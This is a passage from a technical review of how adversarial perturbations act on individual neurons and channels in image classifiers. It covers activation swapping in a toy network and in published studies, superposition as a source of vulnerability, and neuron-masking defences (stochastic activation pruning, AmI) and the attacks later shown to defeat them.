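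Inserting attacked activations into a benign run tests whether they are enough to break the correct prediction, and restoring benign activations in an attacked run tests whether they are enough to repair it. The table gives the margin after each swap in the four-neuron network.

| Neurons swapped | Attacked values inserted into the benign run | Benign values restored in the attacked run |
|---|---|---|
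| None | 4.5 | −3.8 |
| h1 | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| h2 | 4.5 | −3.8 |
| h3 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| h4 | 2.5 | −1.8 |
| h1 and h3 | −1.8 | 2.5 |
| h1 and h4 | −0.5 | 1.2 |
| h3 and h4 | −0.8 | 1.5 |

Restoring any single neuron does not correct the prediction, but restoring any two of h1, h3 and h4 does. The attack lowered the margin to −3.8, and restoring one neuron recovers at most 3.3. Insertion follows the same pattern, since changing one neuron cannot remove the whole benign margin of 4.5.

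Restoring h1 leaves h3 and h4 at their attacked values. Inserting those two values into the benign run produces the same state, so both swaps give −0.8. Every restoration has an equivalent insertion if the swapped neurons belong to one layer and nothing bypasses it. In practice the two directions differ because researchers usually swap only a few neurons at a time, so insertions test states close to the benign run and restorations test states close to the attacked one.

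Swapping activations in different directions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neurons. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two components that must both work for the answer to be right. Corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one does not repair it because the other is still corrupted. If either component is enough alone, restoring one repairs the answer, while corrupting one has no effect. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, also describe a case in which the components' contributions add together, which swaps in either direction can detect.

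The margin in the four-neuron network is a sum of this kind, and swapping h1 moves it by 3.0 in either direction. The predicted class changes only when the margin crosses zero, so recording the margin after each single swap reveals neurons that a researcher would miss by recording only the class.

### Why restoring h3 fails when zeroing it works

Zeroing h3 corrects the prediction, but restoring its benign value does not. This is because h3 shifted the margin by 1.5 toward B even before the attack, and only zeroing removes that shift.

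Zeroing can therefore repair damage that the attack did elsewhere. Suppose a different attack changes only h1, lowering it from 2 to 0.3. The margin falls to −0.6. Zeroing h3 raises the margin to 0.9, but restoring h3 has no effect because the attack left it unchanged. A defender may accept either kind of repair, but only repair by restoration shows that the attack worked through the neuron.

In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) measured how much the choice of replacement can matter in a model of the fruit fly's visual system. Dhawan replaced the signal in each of the model's 604 classes of connection with its average over other stimuli. A gradient estimate designed for this replacement had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the measured effects. An estimate designed for replacement with zero had a correlation of only 0.126, although it separated important connections from unimportant ones nearly as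 well.

### Three channels that break a network

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, inserted attacked channels into benign runs. They split a network after its first convolutional layer into $g_A$, which turns an image into channels, and $g_B$, which turns the channels into logits. The benign image gives channels $h = g_A(x)$ and the attacked one gives $h' = g_A(x')$. For a chosen set of channels $\Phi$, they build the mixture

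$$h^{\Phi} = h \cdot m^{\Phi} + h' \cdot (1 - m^{\Phi})$$

The mask $m^{\Phi}$ is 0 for the channels in $\Phi$ and 1 for the others, so the chosen channels take their attacked values. The second part of the network then computes logits from the mixed activations.

They measure the effect in two ways, averaging over images that the network classifies correctly without an attack:

$$\mathrm{AEL}_{\Phi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g_B(h) - g_B(h^{\Phi})\rVert_2\right], \qquad \mathrm{AEA}_{\Phi} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(y, \hat{y}^{\Phi})\right]$$

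The average effect on logits (AEL) is the distance the logits move. The average effect on accuracy (AEA) is the share of images that the network gets wrong after the swap.

The attack was Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack. It reduced accuracy to zero on all three networks, none of which had any defence:

| Dataset | Network | First-layer channels | l-infinity limit | Largest effects reported |
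|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten threes and sevens | Four-layer network | 16 | 0.30 | No major effect from one channel; over 70 points from some sets of 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 16 | 8/255 | Up to 19 points from one channel; 98 points from 3 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | EfficientNetV2 | 32 | 8/255 | Over 50 points from some sets of 4 |

On CIFAR-10, swapping in the attacked values of three particular channels made the network misclassify almost everything, even though the other 13 channels kept their benign values. Most of the other 559 sets of three had little effect. The channels that did the most damage in these sets also did the most damage when swapped alone. Coppola and Lee suggest that a small change in the first layer grows as it passes through the network, which fits the growth from layer to layer that Zhang and colleagues measured.

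The experiment shows that these three attacked channels are enough to break the prediction, but not whether the attack suppressed evidence for the right class or created evidence for the wrong one. In the four-neuron network, inserting either h1, which the attack suppresses, or h4, which it exploits, lowers the margin. An attacker also can't alter only these three channels, because all 16 respond to the same pixels.

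Coppola and Lee score a channel by averaging the effects of all sets of a given size that contain it. A harmless channel therefore gets credit for the effects of the channels grouped with it. In the four-neuron network, h2 has no effect, but its average loss of margin over pairs would be 2.8. Subtracting the effect of the same set without the channel, as the Shapley value does, would avoid this. The averages can still rank the channels correctly, but they understate the differences between them.

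### The same channels under other attacks

Coppola and Lee repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with two other attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses gradients, while HopSkipJump uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Sets of channels that strongly affected the logits under one attack also did so under the others, and the ranking hardly changed. If this holds more widely, a defender could use one attack to find a network's vulnerable channels and expect the same channels to be vulnerable to other attacks.

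Under Auto-PGD, swapping three channels could make the network's accuracy collapse. Under the other two attacks, accuracy collapsed only after Coppola and Lee had swapped almost all 16 channels. They conclude that these two attacks spread their effect across more channels.

The difference may instead come from how far each attack overshoots the decision boundary. Auto-PGD uses its whole budget and keeps increasing the loss after the prediction has changed. Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump search for the smallest change that causes an error, so they tend to stop just past the boundary. If we shrink every change in the four-neuron attack to 55% of its size, the margin is about −0.07. Restoring any one of h1, h3 and h4 now repairs the prediction, and inserting any two no longer breaks it. The number of neurons needed changes even though the attack is spread over the neurons in the same proportions.

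The rankings may also agree for a reason that has little to do with the attacks. AEL is a distance and ignores direction, so a channel that raises every logit equally would score highly without affecting the prediction. A channel that strongly amplifies its input could therefore rank high under any attack.

Coppola and Lee found that channels with larger kernels tended to be more vulnerable. A kernel is the set of weights a channel applies to the image, and they measured its size by its l2 norm. They suggest that large weights magnify the perturbation. However, as with neuron sensitivity, rescaling a channel can change the norm without changing the effect of any swap, so the norm can't be the whole cause. The correlation is also based on few kernels. The plot has a point for each channel at each set size from 1 to 15, so on CIFAR-10 it counts the same 16 kernels 15 times. Coppola and Lee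 call for tests on more datasets and networks.

### Restoring neurons in GoogLeNet

Rathi and Yu, in *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, went in the other direction and restored benign activations in attacked runs. This was a student project for a Stanford course in 2024, so it deserves less weight than a reviewed study. They took 256 ImageNet pictures and the network GoogLeNet, which classified 74% of them correctly, and used PGD to push each picture towards a randomly chosen wrong class. Accuracy fell to zero. They then restored every convolutional channel in turn and measured

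$$\text{patch effect} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{attacked}}}{d_{\text{benign}} - d_{\text{attacked}}}$$

where $d$ is the logit of the original class minus the logit of the attack's target class. A patch effect of 0 means that restoring the neuron did nothing, and 1 means that it recovered the whole benign difference.

For each picture, one neuron stood out. In the example Rathi and Yu plot, restoring it had an effect of 0.208, compared with an average of 0.002 over all neurons. Across the pictures, the best neuron's effect was about 0.200 above the average. Rathi and Yu tested whether these maxima were greater than zero, which is a weak test because the largest of thousands of noisy values is nearly always positive. The hundredfold gap in their example is more convincing.

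A patch effect of 0.2 usually isn't enough to correct the prediction. In the four-neuron network, correcting it takes an effect of 0.46, but restoring h1, h3 or h4 alone has an effect of only 0.36, 0.40 or 0.24, respectively. If a network's confidence in the wrong class after an attack equals its earlier confidence in the right one, correcting the prediction takes an effect of at least 0.5.

Restoring small groups of neurons worked somewhat better. Rathi and Yu chose the groups with a version of the algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which starts with the whole network and discards components whose patch effect is below a threshold, here 0.1. Most groups had two or three neurons, and the largest had 11. The average effect was still only 0.261. In one case, the attack had made the network classify a picture of a wooden spoon as an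 ox with 99.94% confidence. Restoring a group of neurons made the network classify it as a wooden spoon again, with 99.83% confidence. Rathi and Yu don't report how many predictions this method corrected.

Rathi and Yu found that the best neuron to restore varied widely, with 184 different neurons for the 256 pictures. Some variety is unavoidable when both the pictures and the target classes differ, but there were still 54 different neurons when they attacked one picture towards 256 different classes, and 87 when they attacked 256 pictures towards one class. This is a problem for rankings from benign inputs, because a benign picture gives only one ranking, while the neuron that best undoes the attack also depends on which wrong class the attacker chooses. Rathi and Yu tried only one fixed picture and one fixed target, so other choices could give different counts.

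They also tried to rebuild the benign picture from the attacked one, using PGD to change it slightly until the best neuron returned to its benign activation. GoogLeNet then classified 22% of the pictures correctly, and only 7% kept the attack's label. Most got a third label, so matching the neuron removed the attack's label far more often than it restored the correct one. The project doesn't include a control with randomly chosen neurons, which would show how much of the effect comes from changing the picture at all.

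### Early layers or late layers

Of the 256 best neurons in GoogLeNet, 254 were in layer 32 or later. Rathi and Yu conclude that PGD exploits neurons in later layers. This seems to contradict Coppola and Lee, who broke a network through three channels in its first layer.

The direction of the swap could explain the difference. If a few attacked channels in an early layer are enough to cause an error, the others can still cause it after one is restored. Coppola and Lee's experiments on ResNet-20 support this explanation. Most combinations of seven attacked channels in the first layer had large effects under Auto-PGD. Swapping in seven attacked channels is equivalent to restoring the other nine, so restoring more than half of the layer often left much of the damage in place. Early channels can therefore matter a great deal even if restoring them one at a time has tiny patch effects.

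Late neurons also have an advantage in this test. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a neuron's benign activation comes from a run in which every earlier layer was benign too. Restoring a late neuron brings back the result of the earlier layers' benign processing, so a large patch effect doesn't show that the damage began in that neuron.

The two studies used different networks, datasets and attacks, so this explanation needs to be tested by swapping activations in both directions on one network. Nobody appears to have published such a test for small image perturbations in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work studies other kinds of input. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) swaps activations both ways in a vision transformer that counts objects, but uses pairs of ordinary images. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) finds the components behind typographic attacks, in which someone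 adds misleading text to an image. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) reports swaps in both directions for malicious instructions to a language model, but the outputs differed in only 6 of its 50 cases.

### States the network never meets

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer swapping to zeroing partly because activations from real runs tend to keep the network closer to its usual states. But mixing activations from two real runs can create a state that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with two neurons whose activations always lie within a circle of radius $r$. If one input puts the activations at the rightmost point of the circle and another puts them at the topmost, taking the first neuron's value from the first input and the second neuron's from the second gives a point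 $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the circle. The same problem arises for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes, where each neuron can take any value in its range whatever the others do.

Restoring only some neurons can create a combination of activations that occurs in neither run, which matters when later neurons respond to that combination. Suppose the four-neuron network had an extra neuron that computes $\max(0,\, 2 - h_1 - h_3)$ and supports A with a weight of 2. The sum of h1 and h3 is 2.5 on the benign image and 2.6 on the attacked one, so the extra neuron outputs 0 in both runs. Restoring h3 alone lowers the sum to 1.5. The extra neuron then outputs 0.5, and the margin rises from −0.5 to +0.5. Restoring h3 would seem to repair the prediction, but the repair would depend on a neuron that is inactive in both original runs.

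Grant and colleagues build a similar case in which an intervention changes the answer only by activating a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs. When they move the altered state back among the natural ones, the answer no longer changes. Unusual mixtures don't always cause trouble, since later layers may ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues recommend checking whether an intervention activates normally inactive units, a check that neither Coppola and Lee nor Rathi and Yu report. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining swaps with ablation and with control swaps of unrelated activations.

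### Checking scores from benign images

Swapping could provide a fairly direct test of the scores that Chen and colleagues compute from benign images. A researcher would rank the neurons, attack new images, restore the benign activations of the highest- and lowest-ranked neurons, and compare the recovered margin with that from random sets of the same size. The random sets are needed because half of all possible pairs in the four-neuron network repair the prediction. Selecting by neuron influence gives h1 and h3, which recover more of the margin than any other pair. Coppola and Lee, like Rathi and Yu, ranked neurons by the swaps themselves, so their results don't show how well a ranking from benign images would have done.

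Testing every combination instead is feasible only in small layers. Coppola and Lee could try all 65,535 sets of 16 channels, but the 512-neuron layer that Chen and colleagues score has about 22 million sets of three alone. Multiplying a neuron's gradient by the difference between its benign and attacked activations can estimate the effect of each swap with little compute. The margin's gradient with respect to h4 is −4 and h4 changes by 0.5, so the estimate is −4 × 0.5 = −2.0, which is the correct effect. Multiplying the gradient by the benign activation gives zero. But the estimate requires the attacked activation, which a defender doesn't have when scoring neurons in advance.

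In a real attack, the defender has only the attacked image, not the benign one that swapping also requires. A defender who had the benign image could simply classify it. Researchers can therefore use swapping, with attacks they create themselves, to check scores estimated on benign images, but swapping can't replace those scores.

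## Whether single neurons are the right thing to score

Gradient scores, removals and swaps all treat the neuron as the unit that carries a prediction, but a network may spread information across many neurons. In such a distributed representation, a property of an image, such as fur or a curved edge, corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations, meaning a particular combination of values across many neurons. A single neuron's score then mixes the contributions of several properties and captures only part of each.

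### The same network with different neurons

The four-neuron network shows how much scores can depend on the choice of neurons. Suppose we replace h1 and h3 with two new neurons, u = h1 + h3 and v = h1 − h3. If u has a weight of 0.5 to both classes, and v has weights of 1.5 to A and −1.5 to B, the logits are the same as before on every image. The scores are not:

| | h1 | h3 | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
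| Benign activation | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Gradient × activation, margin | 6 | −1.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Effect of the attack on the margin | −3.0 | −3.3 | 0 | −6.3 |

In the original version, the attack suppresses a neuron that supports A and exploits one that opposes A. In the new version, the attack does the same damage by suppressing a single supporting neuron.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains when this is a problem. If a layer is purely linear, we can always mix its neurons and undo the mixing in the next layer's weights, so the individual neurons aren't special. If a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, the next layer's weights usually can't undo the mixing. Under the attack, v falls to −0.6, and a ReLU would replace it with zero and change the logits. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer with such a function has a privileged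 basis, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

Channels after a ReLU have a privileged basis, so it makes sense to score them. A transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, has no privileged basis, so scores for its individual units are much less meaningful.

### Three features in two neurons

Features can't each have their own neuron if there are more features than neurons. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store the extra features along directions that are not at right angles to each other. This works because most features are absent from most images, so they rarely disrupt each other. The drawback is interference, which means that when one feature is active, others seem slightly active too.

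An example from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, makes this concrete. Three features, each the evidence for one class, share two neurons. Feature 1 has the direction (1, 0), feature 2 has (0, 1), and feature 3 has (0.71, −0.71). The activations $\mathbf h$ are the sum of the directions $\mathbf v_i$, each multiplied by its feature's strength $a_i$. The network reads a feature by projecting the activations onto its direction:

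$$\mathbf v_j^\top \mathbf h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, \mathbf v_j^\top \mathbf v_i$$

The sum on the right is the interference. The network predicts the class with the highest readout.

| Strengths of features 1, 2, 3 | Neurons | Readouts of features 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, −0.71 |
| 0, 1, 0.8 | 0.57, 0.43 | 0.57, 0.43, 0.09 |
| 0.25, 0.75, 0.35 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

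In the second row, changing only feature 3 makes the network predict class 1, even though feature 1 is absent. The last row shows the most efficient attack, which changes all three features a little. It reaches the boundary between classes 1 and 2 with a change of length 0.5, while feature 2 is still by far the strongest. Without feature 3, the attacker would need a change of length 0.71, which would make features 1 and 2 equally strong, so the prediction would change only when the right answer did.

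Neuron scores can't reveal this weakness. If feature 3 had the direction (0.71, 0.71) instead, it would add equally to the readouts of features 1 and 2, so changing it would not help an attacker move an image from class 2 to class 1. But the two neurons' activations on the benign image and their effects on these two classes would not change, so their scores for this pair of classes would stay the same.

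However, the changes in the neurons still correctly account for the damage. The most efficient attack raises the first neuron by 0.5 and lowers the second by 0.5, and restoring both repairs the prediction. The measured effect of swapping or removing a neuron therefore remains valid under superposition, although superposition makes it harder to say what the neuron represents or to predict from benign images how an attack will move it.

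### Superposition and vulnerability in toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested the link between superposition and attacks on a small network that compresses a list of features $x$ into fewer hidden units and then tries to rebuild it:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. When features are rarely zero, the network stores only as many as it has hidden units and ignores the rest. As sparsity increases, it stores more. Since a stored feature's column in $W$ has a length of about 1, the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden units gives the number of features per dimension.

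Elhage and colleagues then attacked the input with changes of up to 10% of its average length and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features, 20 hidden units and a more conventional gradient attack. They trained 30 networks at different levels of sparsity. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the network stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced the number of features per dimension. In the example they show, average interference was about twice as high in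 the ordinary network as in the robust one.

Changing the sparsity also changes the data, so the different inputs could partly explain the first result. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against the trend they found. The adversarially trained networks provide a partial check, because their superposition changed while the sparsity stayed the same. Those networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so robustness seems to depend on which features interfere as well as how many.

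These networks reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them. Stevinson and colleagues used a toy classifier in which the right answer is the class with the most total evidence, so they could check whether an attack had changed the right answer. With as many hidden units as classes, none of their 1,000 attempts produced an adversarial example. With two hidden units and a fixed perturbation budget, robust accuracy was 75.8% for four classes and 11.1% for eight.

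They could also predict the attacks. The most efficient change to the input depends only on the encoder's weights $W_e$ and the difference between the readout directions of the target class $k$ and the true class $j$:

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top(\mathbf w_k - \mathbf w_j)$$

PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction, compared with about 0 for random ones. If we rotate all the directions together, $\delta$ stays the same, but each neuron's score can change completely. In these toy networks, the angles between features determine the attack, regardless of which neurons store the features.

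### How far this applies to image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer of two to ten hidden units just before the logits, which all ten classes had to share. For each successful attack, they estimated how far the perturbation shifted the logits of the eight classes other than the true class and the target. They then correlated these shifts with the ones they expected from the angles between the classes' weights.

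| Hidden units for ten classes | Correlation with expected pushes | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation is strong where superposition is strong. Geometry probably explains part of this, since a layer with two units can change in only two independent ways, and any change that moves an image from one class to another disturbs the other logits fairly predictably.

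Stevinson and colleagues use the last column to argue that vulnerability isn't just a result of low capacity, because accuracy on unaltered images rose with width and accuracy under attack hardly did. But the column also shows that giving each class its own dimension left the network almost as vulnerable as before. Superposition among the classes in the last layer therefore can't be the main reason these networks fail, although superposition in earlier layers could be. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

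Gorton and Lewis looked at earlier layers of ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet. Nobody knows the true features there, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately than those of ordinary ones, and Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition. They couldn't think of another explanation, but adversarial training may also make a network ignore fine texture. Its activations would then vary less and be easier to rebuild, whatever the angles between features. Gorton and Lewis also had no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether robustness changed too.

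### How much networks rely on single neurons

In 2018, before most of this work on superposition, Morcos and colleagues raised a related doubt by studying how much networks rely on single directions, meaning one unit or any combination of units. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels, both when the researchers set units to zero and when they added random noise to all units. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, the five that generalised best withstood the removal of units better than the five that generalised worst.

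Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel during training, made networks depend less on single units and made those units less selective for particular classes. On CIFAR-10, the negative correlation between selectivity and importance came mostly from early layers. Later layers showed no relationship, so a neuron near the output that responded mainly to cats was no more likely than others to be important, at least for accuracy over all classes. Morcos and colleagues tested networks by removing units and adding random noise, so their results don't show whether networks that rely less on single units also resist attacks better.

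A few neurons can have large effects even when representations are distributed. Removing 16 filters chosen by Shapley value made a set of attacks on Inception-v3 fail, and inserting just three attacked channels broke a ResNet-20. These results justify measuring the effects of individual channels, even if each channel carries parts of many features.

### Scoring neurons jointly

If a prediction depends on combinations of neurons, one remedy is to score the combinations. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, look for a neuron path, a set with one neuron from each layer. They scale the activations $w_1, \ldots, w_N$ of the chosen neurons together from zero to their actual values, and add up the gradients of the correct class's probability $F$ along the way:

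$$\mathrm{JAS} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \int_0^1 \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F(\alpha w_1, \ldots, \alpha w_N)}{\partial w_l}\, d\alpha$$

There are too many possible paths to try them all, so the search is greedy. It picks the highest-scoring neuron in the first layer, then the neuron in the second layer that gives the highest joint score with the first, and so on. This can miss two neurons that are useful only together if the earlier one scores poorly by itself.

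The formula is also an odd measure of joint influence, because it multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradients of all the others. For h1 and h3, with the margin as $F$, the activations add up to 2.5 and the gradients to 3 − 3 = 0, so the joint score is zero. But removing both neurons lowers the margin by 4.5. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient would give 4.5, because the integral would then equal how much the output falls when the set is removed. A researcher could measure that drop with two runs of the network and no gradients.

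Still, the paths had more effect than those found by two other methods. The table gives the change in ImageNet accuracy after Wang and colleagues set one neuron per layer to zero. ViT-B-16 and MAE-B-16 have nearly the same structure but different pretraining.

| How the neurons were chosen | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-32 | MAE-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation | +0.07% | +0.16% | −2.80% |
| Integrated gradients, layer by layer | −0.50% | −1.41% | −15.67% |
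| Joint score | −2.40% | −5.28% | −26.50% |

In ViT-B-16, removing the best path found for each image left most predictions unchanged, which suggests that they depend on many more neurons. MAE-B-16's predictions depended much more on a few neurons. Doubling the chosen neurons instead of removing them raised accuracy by 2.04% in ViT-B-16 and 7.28% in MAE-B-16. But the score uses each image's correct label, so a defender couldn't choose neurons this way for an attacked image.

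Images of the same class tended to share neurons, and similar classes had similar paths. This could make paths less useful against attacks that push an image towards a similar class, because many of the same neurons would support both the right and wrong answers. Wang and colleagues' main experiments use ordinary images, so it is unclear whether a path found on an ordinary image still carries the prediction after someone attacks that image.

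### Scoring learned features

The other remedy is to replace neurons with features. Once a sparse autoencoder has supplied a direction $\mathbf v_j$ for each feature, gradient times activation carries over directly:

$$s_j = a_j\, \mathbf v_j^\top \nabla_{\mathbf h} F$$

In the network with three features in two neurons, the lead of class 2 over class 1, $F$, has gradients of −1, 1 and −1.41 along the three features. The gradient alone therefore shows that feature 3 is the most damaging one to raise, which no score for the two neurons could show. But feature 3 is absent from the benign image, so multiplying its gradient by its activation gives a score of zero, as it did for h4.

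This problem could be worse for features than for neurons, because most features are inactive on any given image. Gorton and Lewis counted active features in ResNet18 on 100,000 images per condition. In the last stage, an average of 126 features were active on benign images and 351 under PGD. So on average, at least 225 (64%) of the features active on an attacked image were inactive on the benign version, where gradient times activation would have scored them zero.

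Some of these extra features may be artefacts. If the autoencoder was trained on benign images, it may need many weakly active features to approximate activations unlike those in its training data. A one-step attack raised the number of active features in the last stage only from 126 to 128. If that attack also caused errors, as one-step attacks usually do in undefended networks, then the network can make errors without a large rise in active features.

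Stevinson and colleagues checked whether autoencoder features capture an attack at all. They took a large vision transformer and autoencoders with 49,152 features for each layer's 768 dimensions, and replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. They used images that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it:

| Accuracy with a reconstructed layer | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
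|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign images | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Attacked images | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |

The attack nearly always survived the reconstruction, so the features must contain most of what makes it work. At layer 11, however, the reconstruction lost enough information to cause errors on 14% of benign images, so scores for these features would miss part of what the network uses. Layer 11 is close to the output, where neuron scores have been most useful. Stevinson and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. They compared how many features were active and how much the active sets overlapped, but did not score each feature's effect on the prediction.

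Features can also be chosen to limit how much an attacker can change them. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, compared principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which images vary most, with a sparse version in which each direction uses only some of the pixels. For a linear classifier on top of such features, they derived the exact size of perturbation it can withstand, which grows as the combined weights from pixels to classes shrink. In their experiments, the sparse version was also more robust with nonlinear classifiers. This supports looking for features that small changes to the image barely affect.

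## Testing the scores by masking or reweighting neurons

If a score correctly identifies the neurons that support each class, silencing or weakening the other neurons should make a network harder to fool. Several defences rely on this idea. The early ones seemed strong until other researchers attacked them, and the way they failed affects how much to trust the later ones.

### Keeping the most active neurons

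The simplest score is the size of a neuron's activation. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, use it to decide which neurons to switch off each time the network runs. In a layer with activations $h_1, \ldots, h_m$, they draw $r$ neurons at random, with replacement, and favour the more active ones. They set every neuron that they never drew to zero, and divide the survivors by their chance of surviving:

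$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}, \qquad q_j = 1 - (1 - p_j)^r, \qquad \hat h_j = \begin{cases} h_j / q_j & \text{if drawn} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The division keeps each neuron's average output the same, so the method works on a finished network without further training.

However, a very active neuron may support the wrong class. With four draws in the four-neuron network, h1 survives 97% of the time on the benign image but only 67% on the attacked one, while h3 goes from 46% to 86%. The attack makes h3, the neuron it exploits most, the most likely to survive. Pruning this layer also can't correct the answer on average, because the last layer is linear and the average margin stays at −3.8. Pruning earlier layers can change the average, but the score still doesn't favor neurons that support the true class.

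Dhillon and colleagues applied the method to a ResNet-20 trained normally on CIFAR-10 and attacked it in repeated gradient steps:

| Network and attack | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, attacked directly | 89.8% | 66.3% | 50.1% | 31.0% |
| Pruned, attacked directly | 83.3% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| Pruned, using examples made for the original | 83.3% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 50.8% |

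In the last row, examples made for the original network did much more damage than those made with knowledge of the defence, although an attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as one who ignores it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* treats this kind of reversal as evidence that a defence only makes gradients less useful to the attacker. Here every run switches off different neurons, so a gradient estimated from a few runs is noisy. Dhillon and colleagues noticed the reversal and attributed it to this noise, but still concluded that pruning protects networks.

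*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* averaged the gradient over ten runs at each step and reported that accuracy fell to 9% at a limit of 0.015, about 4/255, and to 0% at 0.031, about 8/255. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, attribute this result to a mistake in Carlini's version of the defence. The original averaged its outputs over many runs. Carlini's version didn't, and needed twice the recommended number of draws to keep its accuracy on unaltered images, which weakened the pruning. Against the correct version, the 2018 attack forced the chosen wrong class on fewer than half of the images, even after more than 10,000 steps.

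Dhillon and Carlini then ran images through the pruned network but took the gradients from the unpruned one. This reduced accuracy to 0.1% at the same limit of 0.031, which showed that the defence was broken, although the first published proof of this was wrong.

### Strengthening the neurons for eyes, noses and mouths

In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) tried to detect attacks on a face recognition network instead of correcting them. They argued that a network recognises an unaltered face from features such as the nose, while an attack works through neurons that don't correspond to any feature a person would recognise.

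To find the neurons for noses, they pasted other people's noses onto a face and kept the neurons that changed more than the median for their layer. They also pasted the original nose onto other faces and kept the neurons that changed no more than the median. A neuron became a "witness" for noses if it passed both tests by majority vote over ten images. They repeated this for each eye and for mouths, and found fewer than 20 witnesses per feature in each layer.

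The witnesses seem to track these features, though the evidence is only correlational. Tao and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell from the witnesses' activations whether a picture contained a given feature, and it was right in 93.5% to 99.0% of cases. A classifier that used a whole layer of 4,096 neurons was right in 83.0% to 95.5%.

The detector runs the image through the network twice, once normally and once with altered activations, and raises an alarm if the two answers differ. In the altered run, a witness with activation $v$ grows, and any other neuron above the witnesses' average shrinks:

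$$v' = \left(1.15 + 1 - e^{-(v - \min)/(\beta\sigma)}\right) v \qquad\text{or}\qquad v' = e^{-(v-\mu)/(\alpha\sigma)}\, v$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the witnesses' activations in that layer. Tao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 100 and $\beta$ to 60. They report that the detector caught 94% of adversarial examples, averaged over seven kinds of attack, and raised false alarms on 9.91% of unaltered images. Feature squeezing, an older detector that simplifies the image before the second run, caught 55% and had a false alarm rate of 23.32%.

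With these settings, the method changes most neurons only slightly. It strengthens a witness three standard deviations above the minimum by about 20%, and weakens another neuron three standard deviations above the mean by only 3%. But in the pooling layers it also trims the edges from the non-witnesses' grids and stretches what remains back to full size, for instance from 24 by 24 to 28 by 28. Nearly all neurons are non-witnesses, so the effect is similar to zooming in on the face. Tao and colleagues count the trimming as part of the weakening. Weakening alone caught 71% to 99% of adversarial examples, depending on the attack, while strengthening alone caught at most 19% for the attacks that used patches or printed glasses. Much of the detection may therefore have come from the zoom and had little to do with which neurons were witnesses.

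*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) concluded that AmI is not robust. Carlini optimised the image against the original network only. He picked a random wrong person, altered the image until the network recognised that person with high confidence, and checked whether the run with reweighted neurons gave the same wrong answer. If it didn't, he tried another wrong person. The attack always succeeded eventually, after a median of 25 attempts, with changes to the image limited to 0.01 (about 2.5/255).

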